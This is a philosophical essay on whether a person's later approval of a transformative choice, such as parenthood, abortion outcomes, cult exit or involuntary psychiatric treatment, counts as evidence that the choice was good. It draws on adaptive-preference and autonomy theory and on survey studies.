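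On Chang's theory, a commitment can create a reason only when a person's other reasons don't settle the question. This limit is the hardest part of the theory to apply, because the woman and her later self may weigh those other reasons differently. Once she is a parent, she may come to think that there was never any doubt. From her point of view, her younger self's commitment then created no reason, because the reasons she already had were enough. And if the earlier self's reasons clearly favoured staying childless, committing to parenthood could not have made it the better choice for her. Chang's theory therefore does not help the later self of someone who chose against good reasons and is now glad of it.

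### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's proposal to choose for the sake of discovery also gives the earlier self a reason that does not depend on what the later self will think. As *Choosing to be changed* explains, a person who cannot imagine an experience can still know whether she wants to discover what it is like and how it will change her. She can choose it for the sake of that discovery, or rationally decline if she would prefer not to find out.

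The same paper describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering work at a hospital in war-torn Syria. She cannot know what the work would be like or how it would change her. On Paul's proposal, she could go because she values finding out. But she already has a better reason. She cares about being a doctor and helping people in need, which supports going however the experience turns out. The paper argues that people should often decide this way, by asking what the values and relationships they now endorse require of them. Paul accepts other rational grounds for choosing, so the disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give discovery.

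Discovery also seems a poor reason for a choice that affects other people. Few would think well of a parent who had a child mainly to see what it would do to her. Julia's reason for coming also matters to the Syrian patients, because a doctor who is there to learn about herself might leave once she had.

Julia's commitments also have a weakness as guides to a transformation, because they justify her choice by what she values now, and the work may change that. If she comes home convinced that foreign doctors do more harm than good, she can still say she had good reasons to go, but not that those reasons have the same force for her today. Her new opinion might be better founded, because she has seen the hospital and can point to facts her earlier self would have recognised as relevant, such as whether the patients got well.

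A person who chooses for the sake of discovery can defend her choice more easily, because she gets what she chose if she finds out what she wanted to know, whether she is delighted or miserable. This makes Paul's reason easy to check without assuming the later self's values. The later self's approval also adds nothing to that reason, since a parent who regrets having a child has discovered just as much as one who is glad.

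## Endorsement produced by manipulation, pressure or narrow options

Someone who chooses a new life for the sake of discovery assumes that living it will shape what she thinks of it. A drug could produce her opinion more directly. Harman's example is a drug that warps its taker's perceptions so that she is glad of choices that harm her. Almost everyone would discount her gladness, but the example doesn't show why. The reason might be that she misperceives the world, that she comes to harm, that nobody has given her a reason to approve, or that she may be unable to stop.

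A later self's endorsement can be suspect even when it involves no false beliefs. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, discusses a pill that would give a man new desires and attachments and leave him better satisfied, while all his beliefs stayed accurate. If he loves his present family, knowing that he would approve afterwards will hardly reassure him. The fact that the pill gives him no reasons to change doesn't explain this reaction. An antidepressant can also change what someone cares about without persuading her of anything, yet when she recovers and says she is glad she took it, her friends believe her.

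One difference is that an antidepressant can disappoint. Some patients feel no better and say so, whereas a drug that works by producing approval leaves nobody to complain. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a choice was good for someone. If she would approve of it 90% of the time when it was good and 30% of the time when it was bad, her approval raises the chance to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

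If she would approve 90% of the time whether or not the change was good, her approval leaves the chance that it was good at 0.5. The drug-taker's approval is worthless as evidence because she would have approved whatever happened. We seldom know these percentages for a real person, but we can get a rough idea of them from how she came to approve.

### The fox and the grapes

Limited options can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences that arise in this way adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the process as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

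Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes against the utilitarian idea that a just arrangement is one that satisfies people's wants. On this view, if a farmer fenced off the grapes, the fox would lose nothing, because he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his preference cannot justify keeping them from him. The preface to a later edition of Elster's book adds that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. Preference satisfaction would then be no help in choosing between policies, just as later approval is no help in choosing between options when a person would come to approve of whichever one they took.

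Adapting to circumstances is often sensible, though. A runner with a ruined knee may take up swimming, work at enjoying it and end up preferring it. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. Elster himself distinguished the fox's change from character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their wants to fit their options. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks Elster never explained the difference properly. The difference can't be that the fox's change was unconscious, since people become hungry and sleepy without planning to and nobody worries about that.

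Colburn answers that the influence on the fox is covert, meaning that it can explain his belief only if it stays hidden from him. The fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he sees that his only ground is that he can't reach them. The swimmer knows exactly why she gave up running, and knowing this does not spoil swimming for her. Colburn borrows another example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Viewers who find out may still want ice cream, but they will then either have some other reason for wanting it or feel the desire as an intrusion.

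Colburn's test does not flag people who knowingly resign themselves to limited options. A woman in a country that bars women from the professions might decide that wanting a career would only make her miserable, and train herself to want something else. She knows why her desires changed, so she passes the test, but her contentment does little to justify the law.

Martha Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences would cover this woman, because it depends on what people come to accept as well as how. One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln who carried bricks for less pay than the men and did not protest that women were never promoted. Nussbaum lists central human capabilities, such as health and education, and argues that a preference for going without them is a bad basis for policy. If a government treated all existing preferences alike, it could not criticise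 an unjust institution whose victims had learned to put up with it.

Jayamma's behaviour may not show an adaptive preference. She might have taken the best job available and saved her energy for things she could change, and she might have accepted equal pay at once if offered it. Nussbaum's approach also needs a prior view of what is good for people. If we already know that unequal pay is bad for Jayamma, the origin of her acceptance explains why that acceptance shouldn't change our minds, but it isn't how we learned that the pay was bad.

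### Disabled people's testimony

This dependence on a prior view matters most when the view is in dispute. In *The Minority Body*, Barnes considers the suspicion that disabled people who value their lives have merely adapted to them. She uses a notion she finds in Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, on which a preference is adaptive if it arose from constrained options and is for something worse than the alternatives. A sceptic who applies this to a deaf woman who is glad to be deaf has to assume that deafness is worse, which the woman denies. According to *Precis of The Minority Body*, dismissing such testimony as adaptive is usually unjustified. It is also what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives someone less credit than she deserves because of prejudice.

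Barnes also argues that the suspicion would apply too widely, because people could dismiss a gay man's happiness with his life in the same way. In the 1950s most people would have found that natural, so she thinks strong intuitions about the lives of minorities deserve little trust. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, doubts that this refutes the sceptic. The sceptic can answer that being gay is no disadvantage in itself, and that she uses the explanation only where she has reason to think a condition is bad. Marsh adds that Barnes's appeal to past mistakes would also apply too widely, because a hermit with no capacity for friendship could use it to defend his way of life.

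Marsh finds it more useful to ask what the testimony is about. A deaf woman's testimony is very good evidence of whether she values being deaf. It is weaker evidence of whether she would have been less happy if she could hear, since she may never have heard anything. Hearing people are no better able to judge how happy they would have been if they were deaf. Her testimony is weaker still as evidence of whether deaf people in general are worse off, because disabled people disagree about their own conditions. Marsh quotes a writer with brittle bones who says she doesn't hate her life but does hate her disability.

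Marsh argues for more trust on the grounds that adaptation affects everyone. People get used to wealth and good health as well as to illness and disappointment. Anyone who discounts a disabled person's contentment because the mind adapts ought to discount her own for the same reason, and few sceptics do. The argument rules out suspicion that falls only on people whose lives the sceptic would not want, though it does not show that either person is right about her own life.

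Barnes does not accept every report. She can discount a hostage who has grown fond of his kidnapper, because there is independent reason to think that captivity has made him unreliable. This seems the right approach, because evidence about what happened to someone can justify doubting their report without assuming that its conclusion is false.

### Khader's revised definition

Serene Khader's definition, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, drops the idea that adaptive preferences must be irrational or unconscious. On her account, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

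- it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
- the person formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing;
- we believe she might change it after examining it and living in better conditions.

A woman who always eats last and gets too little food may be reasoning well about how to keep her place in a household that punishes complaint. Khader can say that her preference is adaptive without calling her foolish. Khader's account also makes the diagnosis testable, since people can improve the woman's circumstances and see what she then wants.

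One difficulty with the test is that better conditions also influence what people prefer. If the woman moves to a city where nobody is expected to eat last and comes to resent her old life, she may have seen something she could not see before, or she may have absorbed her new neighbours' opinions. Her new preference also belongs to a changed later self, so it needs the same scrutiny. Her case is easy to judge because hunger is bad for people on almost any view. It would be much harder if she had given up a quiet religious life for an ambitious one.

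Begon distinguishes adaptive preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's interests from those that are unreliable guides only to what society owes her. A wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well and still be entitled to a ramp. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) argues that what is good for a person can also change over time. Suppose a girl's family lets her imagine no future except running a household. At fifty, after caring about that household all her life, she might gain little from the legal career she would once have enjoyed. The paper holds that a preference like hers for running a household can be good for the person she has become and still be objectionable from the standpoint of the girl who had not yet acquired it.

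### Theories that look at a value's history

Philosophers writing on autonomy, or governing one's own life, have dealt with the same problem in more general terms. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed theories in which people have desires about their desires. In Dworkin's version, a person is autonomous if she can reflect on what she wants and accept it or try to change it in light of these higher-order attitudes. Marilyn Friedman objected with the example of a woman who was brought up to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient desires. On a simple version of the theory, her wish to be obedient should take priority, but Colburn points out that it is the wish we have most reason to suspect. Later endorsement has the same weakness, because whatever changed a person's desires may also have changed her opinion of them.

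John Christman responded by adding the person's history, as Quante (2012) explains in *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

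Alfred Mele's best-known example is about two equally gifted philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works constantly because she has come to value that life, while Beth has other interests. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed, and she wakes with Ann's values. The two women now endorse hard work equally, but the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and control her values. Christman's conditions also exclude Beth's new values, provided she would have resisted the brainwashing had she known about it.

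They are less clear about Ullmann-Margalit's man who became boring. He saw the change coming, disliked the prospect and had the child anyway. His love of family life passes easily if only trying to prevent the change counts as resisting it, but if disliking the prospect is enough, that love is no more his own than Beth's love of work.

According to *Beyond History*, Mele holds that full autonomy also concerns whether a person still holds a value autonomously after the change, and how it influences what she does. A group might, for example, make it impossible for someone to question a belief she freely acquired there.

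### Testing three conditions

These theories suggest three conditions on an endorsement that deserves to count as evidence:

- **Reasons:** the change came about through considerations the person could weigh.
- **Control:** she could have resisted the change, or could reverse it now.
- **Disclosure:** she would still endorse the result if she knew exactly what had caused her to.

Four invented examples show how they work. A woman gradually falls in love with a colleague. A widower comes to care more about his friends than his career. A daughter, now thirty, still holds the values of strict parents who taught her at home and kept her away from outsiders. A student joins a cult that hides its name at first, surrounds her with affection and slowly takes up all her time. Two years later her brother shows her letters in which the founder admits to inventing his revelations, and after weeks of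 argument she leaves.

The reasons condition fits the student's departure well, but applied strictly, it excludes most of the other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reason may never require anyone to love someone romantically. The woman can list her colleague's good qualities, but she would not exchange him for a stranger who had more of them. The widower has learned something true about how short life is, but grief has also changed him in ways that did not come from any argument. Small children can't weigh considerations at all, so everyone's first values would fail the condition, as the daughter's would.

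Mele's idea of bypassing suggests a weaker condition, on which a change need not come from reasons as long as the person can still respond to them. Love usually meets this condition, because the woman would notice if her colleague were cruel. But the cult may meet it too. It gives the student lectures, books and an answer to every doubt, and she thinks hard about them. The problem is that the cult lies to her and controls whom she talks to. The condition therefore has to cover the quality of the reasons and whether she can hear objections to them. A group that sincerely believes its doctrines could still satisfy it by arguing openly.

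The control condition is too strict for bereavement. The widower couldn't prevent his wife's death and can't undo what it did to him, yet nobody thinks this makes his new priorities suspect. He endorses them without preferring that she died. The condition is too lax for recruitment, since the student could have declined the first dinner and the weekend after it. The freedom to leave gives little protection if the change removes the wish to leave, and by the time leaving would mean losing her home and all her friends, she no longer wants to.

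It is more informative to ask whether a person can change her mind now. The daughter's approval of her upbringing means more if she has met people who left the faith and could leave without losing her children or her income. Under those conditions, some people in her position will leave, and her staying shows more than that she had no choice. But this test may not suit every attitude, since most parents could not stop loving their children if they tried, and hardly anyone considers their love defective for that reason.

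The student could also have been forced to leave. In the 1970s some American families hired "deprogrammers", who abducted cult members and argued with them until they gave in. A woman who left that way would fail the control condition. If she then said she was happier outside, her captors' pressure would be a reason to be cautious about that claim. But it would not undermine her belief that the founder was a fraud if she could produce his letters.

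The disclosure condition is close to Colburn's test for covert influence, and it works best for love. The woman probably won't mind learning that she fell for her colleague partly because their desks were close together, but she may feel very differently if she learns that he read her diary and imitated the man she described there. The widower already knows what changed him. Some recruits would leave at once if they learned that their new friends' warmth was scripted.

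Other recruits would stay even after learning they had been deceived, because a cult can teach its members that the deception was kind and that they would never have listened otherwise. Friedman's obedient wife may likewise know that her parents trained her to obey and be grateful to them. A well-designed drug could make its taker glad to have been drugged. If the influence has also changed what she thinks of being influenced, telling her about it won't change her endorsement. Christman's requirement that nothing inhibit reflection gives a reason to discount an exhausted recruit's endorsement, but the drug-taker may reflect calmly and clearly from her new values.

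We could ask instead whether the earlier self would have approved of the change if she had known everything. This test rules out the drug and the cult, and it accepts someone who knowingly chooses a hidden method, such as Colburn's example of a person who fails to reshape his own character and so puts himself in the hands of an expert in covert persuasion. However, the man who feared becoming boring would fail this test, because he knew what was coming and objected to it. He objected to the new values and not to how he would acquire them, so letting his objection decide the matter settles the dispute in the earlier self's favour without examining how the new values arose.

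Requiring endorsement to survive disclosure of its causes can also exclude too much. A doctor who discovers that she chose medicine to outshine her sister might lose heart, although she is good at the work and her patients need her.

Requiring all three conditions would therefore discount the widower's approval of how he changed, and nearly everyone's approval of how childhood shaped them, while requiring only one would count the cult member's. The conditions are better treated as clues to whether the person would have approved no matter what. The student's isolation and the lies she was told matter because they would have won her over to a harmful group as readily as to a good one. Bereavement does not produce approval so reliably. Many widowers come to think that grief made them bitter or that they withdrew from people who could have helped, so when one is glad of his new priorities, his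 approval is some evidence in their favor.

### What an acceptable origin establishes

The student who left after reading the letters satisfies all three conditions, so we have no reason to suspect that her brother manufactured her approval. Her approval still doesn't show that leaving was good for her. The letters prove that the founder lied, but not that her new life will make up for the friends and sense of purpose she has lost. She may also be glad to be out partly because she now finds her former self embarrassing.

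A bad origin does not prove that an endorsement is mistaken, either. Someone whose friends trick him into attending a concert may discover a lasting love of music. The trick gives him a reason to check his enthusiasm, but twenty years of listening may be enough to confirm it.

Nobody deceived or pressured the fourteen-year-old mother in Harman's example, and she knows exactly why she is glad of her choice. Her gladness is still very weak evidence that she chose wisely, so a later endorsement can prove little even when it doesn't come from manipulation or pressure.

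## What people report after life-changing choices

Harman's young mother is imaginary, but researchers have asked thousands of real people what they think of choices and events that changed their lives. They can ask a person how happy she is, whether she decided rightly, or whether she would rather have had the other life. The first question doesn't compare her life with any other. Only the last two concern endorsement, and her answers to them can differ, as the young mother's do.

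### Parents who would choose differently

Piotrowski (2021), in *How many parents regret having children*, asked Polish parents to choose between two answers: if they could go back in time, they would become parents again, or they would choose a life without children. In a sample of 1,175 parents aged 18 to 40, drawn from a paid online panel to match the population, 13.6% chose a life without children. In another sample of 1,280 parents aged 18 to 30, 10.7% did. The question measures whether parents prefer having children to not having them. Each parent answered it once, so we don't know how many would have given the same answer five years earlier or later.

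Piotrowski also describes a 2016 German survey that asked a representative sample of parents whether they agreed that, if they could choose again today, they would not want children. Eight percent fully agreed and another 11% rather agreed. In a 2013 American poll, 7% of parents over 45 said they would have no children if they could do it over again. Piotrowski's published abstract misprinted the range from these two surveys as "17–8%", which a *Correction* (2024) changed to 7–8%.

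Piotrowski concludes that regret about having children may be about 50% more common in Poland than in Germany, and suggests that Poland's strict abortion law and lower incomes could explain this. But the German figure of 7–8% leaves out parents who answered "rather agree". The Polish parents he surveyed had no such middle option, so hesitant parents had to choose a side. If all the hesitant Germans had chosen regret, the German figure would have been 19%, higher than either Polish one. The surveys support a rough range for how common regret is better than they support a ranking of countries.

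Regret was more common among parents in difficult circumstances. In the first Polish sample, 27.3% of single parents would have chosen a life without children, against 9.8% of married ones. Among parents with serious money problems it was 21.4%. Mothers and fathers hardly differed. Parents who regretted having children also reported more symptoms of depression and more abuse and neglect in their own childhoods. A depressed person may think badly of any life she might have led, so some of this regret may have little to do with parenthood. Regret may also contribute to depression. Piotrowski cites a study that followed 100 Mexican American teenagers from late pregnancy until their babies were a year old, in which regret and the stress of parenting seemed to reinforce each other.

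Between 86% and 89% of the Polish parents endorsed having children, but the question leaves unclear whether they should keep their actual children in mind. A father who takes it to mean that his daughter would not exist will say he would have her again, even if he thinks he was wrong to start a family at nineteen.

### After an abortion, and after a refusal

The Turnaway Study, run from the University of California, San Francisco, recruited women who sought abortions at 30 American facilities between 2008 and 2010. Some had the abortion, while clinics turned others away because their pregnancies were too far advanced.

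*Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari and colleagues, 2020) analyses interviews with 667 women who had an abortion. Interviewers telephoned them about a week afterwards and then every six months for five years. Each time, they asked each woman whether, given the situation, the decision had been right for her. The researchers counted "don't know" as a no. In each round, about 95% of the women interviewed said yes. Using a statistical model to adjust for dropouts and differences between the women, the researchers estimated the figure at 97.5% after a week and 99.0% after five years.

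*Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes feeling bad about an abortion from thinking it was a mistake, and the study measured the two separately. According to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that works on reproductive health, 41% of women who had an abortion close to the clinic's time limit felt some regret a week later, while 90% felt relief. Most of the feelings faded. After five years, 84% of the women had mainly positive emotions about the abortion or hardly any, and 6% had mainly negative ones.

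Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to join the study. Rocca and colleagues see no reason to think that whether women joined depended on how their emotions would later change. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about the trend in women's emotions, but a weaker one to doubts about how many considered their decision right, since a woman already troubled by her decision might not have wanted to discuss it with strangers twice a year. After five years, 97.7% of those who thought their community would look down on them considered the decision right, compared with 99.5% of those who expected no disapproval. The gap appeared only after two or three years. Perhaps the community's standards gradually affected some women's judgments, or perhaps women who came to doubt their decision noticed more disapproval.

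Nearly all these women approved of their choice within days, so a change of values can't explain much of their later approval. The women whom clinics turned away are closer to the young mother in Harman's example. The study's researchers published these women's answers in 2021, and Snyder (2024), in *The Overlooked Findings of the Turnaway Study*, quotes them at length on the website of Secular Pro-Life, an anti-abortion group. A week after the refusal, 65% wished they could have had the abortion or didn't know. The share fell to 12% soon after the birth, to 7% around the child's first birthday and to 4% after five years. This question measures whether the women preferred what happened to the alternative.

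Snyder objects that the researchers apply a double standard, describing the first group's approval as a judgement that they had decided rightly but the second group's as a way of coping. She has a point, because almost everyone in both groups ended up at peace with what had happened, and the percentages are no reason to believe one group over the other. But the two groups didn't say the same thing. A woman who no longer wishes she had had an abortion hasn't said that the clinic was right to refuse her one, or that she would have been worse off with it. Most of the second group had also changed their minds, whereas the first group kept the view they already held.

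The second group's preferences don't reflect everything that happened to them. Replying to a newspaper columnist in a letter, *How Being Denied an Abortion Affects Women*, study leader Diana Greene Foster agreed that most of the women eventually reconcile themselves to parenting. But she pointed out that women who carried unwanted pregnancies to term had worse physical health for years, and that two died from childbirth. The women who died could not be among those who said five years later that they no longer wished for an abortion.

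The 4% also leaves out many of the women whom clinics refused. *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being* puts their number at 231, but the percentages are based on only 161. According to a comment on *Reason and Abortion*, a discussion on the blog Bet On It, the rest had an abortion elsewhere or miscarried. The women who found another clinic probably included many of those who most wanted an abortion, so the figures may exaggerate how readily refused women come to accept the outcome.

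Snyder (2021), in *Five years later, 96% of women denied abortion no longer wish they...*, reports from Foster's book that after five years 15% of women who had placed the baby for adoption still wished for the abortion, compared with 2% of those raising the child. This fits Harman's explanation, that love for the child produces the later preference. But 15% is perhaps four women, since about 25 of the 161 must have chosen adoption for the two rates to average 4%. Most of the women who chose adoption also no longer wished for the abortion. Some had been unsure from the start, since about a third did not wish for it even a week after the refusal. Others may have come to think that the child's life mattered no matter who raised the child, which is closer to Setiya's explanation than to Harman's.

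### When a coin decides

People who make different choices usually wanted different things to begin with, so their later verdicts are hard to compare. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by inviting undecided people to toss a coin on his website. Over a year, they tossed more than 20,000 coins about decisions such as whether to leave a job or a partner, and Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. People whose coin came up for change were more likely to make one. When the decision was important, they were also happier after six months than people whose coin came up for carrying on as before.

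The two groups differed only by chance at the start, so the later difference in their happiness is hard to explain by the kind of person who makes changes. The difference also shows that people don't simply adapt to whatever happens to them, because then both groups would have been equally happy.

Levitt mainly measured happiness rather than endorsement, although he also asked people whether they would make the same choice again. The participants had volunteered, and many did not answer the later surveys. Those whose choices had turned out very badly might have been especially unwilling to reply. Participants were also undecided enough to let a coin choose for them, so the result is weak evidence about a person who clearly objects to a change, like the man who dreaded becoming boring. Six months may also be too short for a new job or a separation to alter anyone's core values.

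### Disability from inside and outside

People often misjudge lives they haven't lived. Gerhart and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked 233 emergency care workers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, but 92% of a comparison group with such injuries were glad. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The Disability Paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54% of those with serious and lasting disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent.

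The results show that the emergency workers' estimates were badly wrong, which matters when such workers advise newly injured patients. Neither result shows that disabled people prefer being disabled. Being glad to be alive means preferring life to death, and rating one's quality of life involves no comparison.

Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used yearly surveys of 679 Germans and 272 Britons from before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction with life fell, and on average it recovered little. So people can be much more content than outsiders expect and still be less content than they used to be. The people surveyed became disabled as adults, so their experience does not tell us what to expect for someone who, like Stevie, has been deaf from birth.

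Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, compared patients who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with former patients whose surgeons had reversed it. The former patients placed a lower value on life with a colostomy than the current patients did. Both groups had lived with and without one, yet each thought better of its present state, as in the example of people who moved between city and country. This doesn't show which group is right, since the current patients may be making the best of their situation and the former patients may have forgotten how well they managed.

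### Predicting one's own values

To predict whether she will be glad of a choice, a person has to predict what she will care about. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected these to change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. In one experiment, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

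These answers measure expected and remembered change, not happiness or endorsement. The researchers compared different people, so the gap might arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed. They checked this against a survey that had tested the same adults' personalities about a decade apart, and the change it recorded was close to what their participants remembered. The check covered personality but not values. Later, Haas and Omura (2022), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, found a larger gap among Americans than among Japanese for personality and life satisfaction.

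If people do underestimate such changes, someone who predicts that she would hate parenthood may be picturing her present self with a baby, rather than the later self whose approval she is trying to predict. The finding also complicates studies of parents, because people's values shift over ten years whether or not they have children. A mother who now judges by new standards might have acquired some of them anyway.

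### Learning a fact or acquiring a standard

Suppose two women expected to dislike family life, had children, and would both choose to have them again. The first finds small children funnier than she had thought and can still read in the evenings. She was wrong about the facts, and her life is better than she expected by the standards she always had. The second no longer reads, as she predicted, but she doesn't miss it and now judges the same facts differently. Both women would give the same answer to Piotrowski's question.

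To tell a correction from a new standard, researchers would have to ask people before the choice what they expected and how much each thing mattered to them, then ask again years later. If a woman's expectations turned out false while her priorities stayed the same, her later approval would be a correction. If her priorities changed, her approval would at least partly reflect a new standard. None of these studies did this for a major choice. Even the Turnaway Study, which reached women within days of the refusal, tracked whether they wished for an abortion but not what they valued.

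One mother, now devoted to her son, told interviewers that she couldn't understand how she had ever thought of having an abortion. Loving him may have helped her see something she had missed, but she also no longer seems to understand her earlier reasons, which may have been good ones at the time.

### What parents can tell other people

Most people who wonder about having children talk to parents they know instead of reading surveys. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that this can be enough for a rational decision. She denies that parenthood is as unimaginable as Paul claims. Harman has a sister seven years younger, for whom she sometimes felt a parent's love, and she had watched a close friend with a first baby. When she had her own child, it felt much as she had expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replied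 that in that case Harman had already had the transformative experience before she became a parent. This reply is consistent with Paul's definition, but in making it he concedes that some people can know roughly what parenthood will be like before they have children.

Harman's main argument is about Cecile, who can't imagine being a parent at all:

1. A person can learn from others how valuable an experience is without knowing what it is like.
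2. Cecile's friends who are parents can tell her what is good and bad about their lives, and so can older friends who never had children.
3. If she has good reason to trust them, she can know whether parenthood would be valuable for her.
4. So she can decide rationally on that basis.

Premise 1 resembles Dougherty and colleagues' Mystery Closet reply. In Harman's version, everyone who has opened a box is glad they did, and she adds that they seem to the observer to lead more fulfilling lives. Premise 2 also requires the views of people who took the other path, which surveys of parents leave out. Cecile's information may still be poor. Harman notes that for a long time people did not talk openly about how common postpartum depression was. In her view, such gaps can make Cecile's decision worse without making it irrational, because rationality depends on the evidence a person has.

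The objection Harman takes most seriously comes from her own earlier work. A parent who asks herself whether having a child made her life better may really be asking whether she is glad the child exists. She is glad because she loves him, so she tells Cecile that parenthood improved her life, even though it may not have.

Harman replies that parents need not make this mistake, and that Cecile can often tell when they do by asking for their reasons. If a mother mainly says that without parenthood she wouldn't have her son, her testimony about the value of the choice deserves little weight. If she can say what she gained, what she lost and what her life would probably have been like otherwise, her attachment to him gives no special reason to doubt her.

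This is good advice, and it shows what a yes or no on a questionnaire leaves out. But it only addresses the confusion between loving a child and having chosen well. A father who avoids that confusion and weighs his gains and losses carefully might still count his lost friendships as a minor loss, because friendship now matters less to him. If Cecile's friends are the centre of her life, his honest answer may not be the right one for her. She would do better to ask him what he gave up, then decide for herself how much it matters.

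Harman gives little weight to happiness surveys, which might offer an independent check on parents' reports. She grants that parents are often less happy than other people in some studies, but answers that the value of parenthood lies in its depth and meaning. She may be right, but the people who opened the box were easier to trust because an observer could see that their lives had improved. If everyday happiness isn't the test, Cecile has less to go on besides what parents say.

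### How much approval adds

When nearly everyone approves, approval can still be evidence, but it is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of people whose choice was good for them later endorse it, and that 80% of people whose choice was bad for them endorse it too. If a friend's choice was as likely to be good as bad, her endorsement raises the chance that it was good only from 0.5 to about 0.54. If she regrets it, the chance falls to

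0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20.

A few regretful parents may tell Cecile more than many contented ones, provided their regret doesn't come from a depression that would have made them unhappy with or without children.

For the same reason, high approval rates are a poor way to rank options. Of the Turnaway women, 99% thought their abortion had been the right decision, and 96% of those who were refused one and gave birth no longer wished for one. The three-point gap can't show which outcome was better for the women, because the two groups answered different questions and lost members in different ways. The figures do refute the predictions that most women come to regret an abortion and that most women who are refused one go on wishing for it.

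Comparing people who made the same choice is more useful. Nearly all parents love their children, so love alone doesn't explain why single parents in Poland regretted parenthood almost three times as often as married ones. Money, help at home or the end of a relationship may explain it. A woman thinking of having a child on her own can learn about these beforehand and judge them by her current values. Piotrowski's figures can't show which matters most, and some of the single parents may have been unhappy for other reasons.

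## Later approval as a justification for changing someone else

Only 4% of the women whom clinics had refused an abortion still wished five years later that they had had one. A clinic that used this figure to defend its refusals would be relying on the permission claim, that a person's later endorsement justifies whoever changed her life. Turning someone away may need less defence than doing something to her against her will, so compulsory psychiatric treatment is a harder test of the claim. One defence of such treatment relies on patients' later gratitude.

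### The "thank you" theory

The American psychiatrist Alan Stone set out this defence in the 1970s and called it the "thank you" theory. It assumes, as *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process* explains, that a patient who is temporarily unable to make life-sustaining choices will be grateful on recovery that a clinician stepped in. The argument goes like this:

1. The patient refuses treatment because her illness has impaired her judgement.
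2. Treatment will restore her judgement.
3. She will then be grateful that doctors overrode her refusal.
4. So doctors may override it now.

Besides relying on the patient's later gratitude, Stone wanted courts to establish that the patient was severely ill and in serious distress, and that an effective treatment was available.

Researchers have tested premise 3 by asking patients. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later thought that their involuntary admission had been justified or their treatment beneficial. According to *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, researchers in ten European countries interviewed 1,353 patients three months after involuntary admission, and 62.6% approved of it. Among patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7% approved, compared with 64.6% of the rest.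 The researchers reached only two-thirds of the patients in the study, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 42%, if everyone they missed disapproved, to about 75%, if everyone they missed approved.

Some of these patients may never have objected. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* reports that nearly a third of involuntary patients in Norway said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. The theory is about patients who refused at first and changed their minds. Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's “thank you” theory*, interviewed 60 state hospital patients again as they left. Just under 40 were involuntary patients who had initially doubted the value of being there, and 15 of these now thought it had helped. An American study described in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found that about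 half of the patients who had at first denied needing hospital changed their minds.

Even these patients were not necessarily grateful. According to *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, patients who felt coerced on admission still felt coerced at follow-up and did not appear grateful, even if they had come to believe they needed hospital. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports a similar gap in South Africa. At discharge, two-thirds of the patients recognised that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted.

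Other patients do say thank you, or something close to it. One quoted in *Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia* said of a treatment order, "It showed somebody cared". Such approval is some evidence that an order helped, because many patients who went through the same thing don't express it. *Endorsement of personal benefit of outpatient commitment* (2003) describes people under court order to accept treatment while living at home. Most did not think the order had benefited them, but those whose treatment had gone well were about twice as likely as the others to think it had. So if we start with an even chance that an order helped someone, her approval raises it to about two in three.

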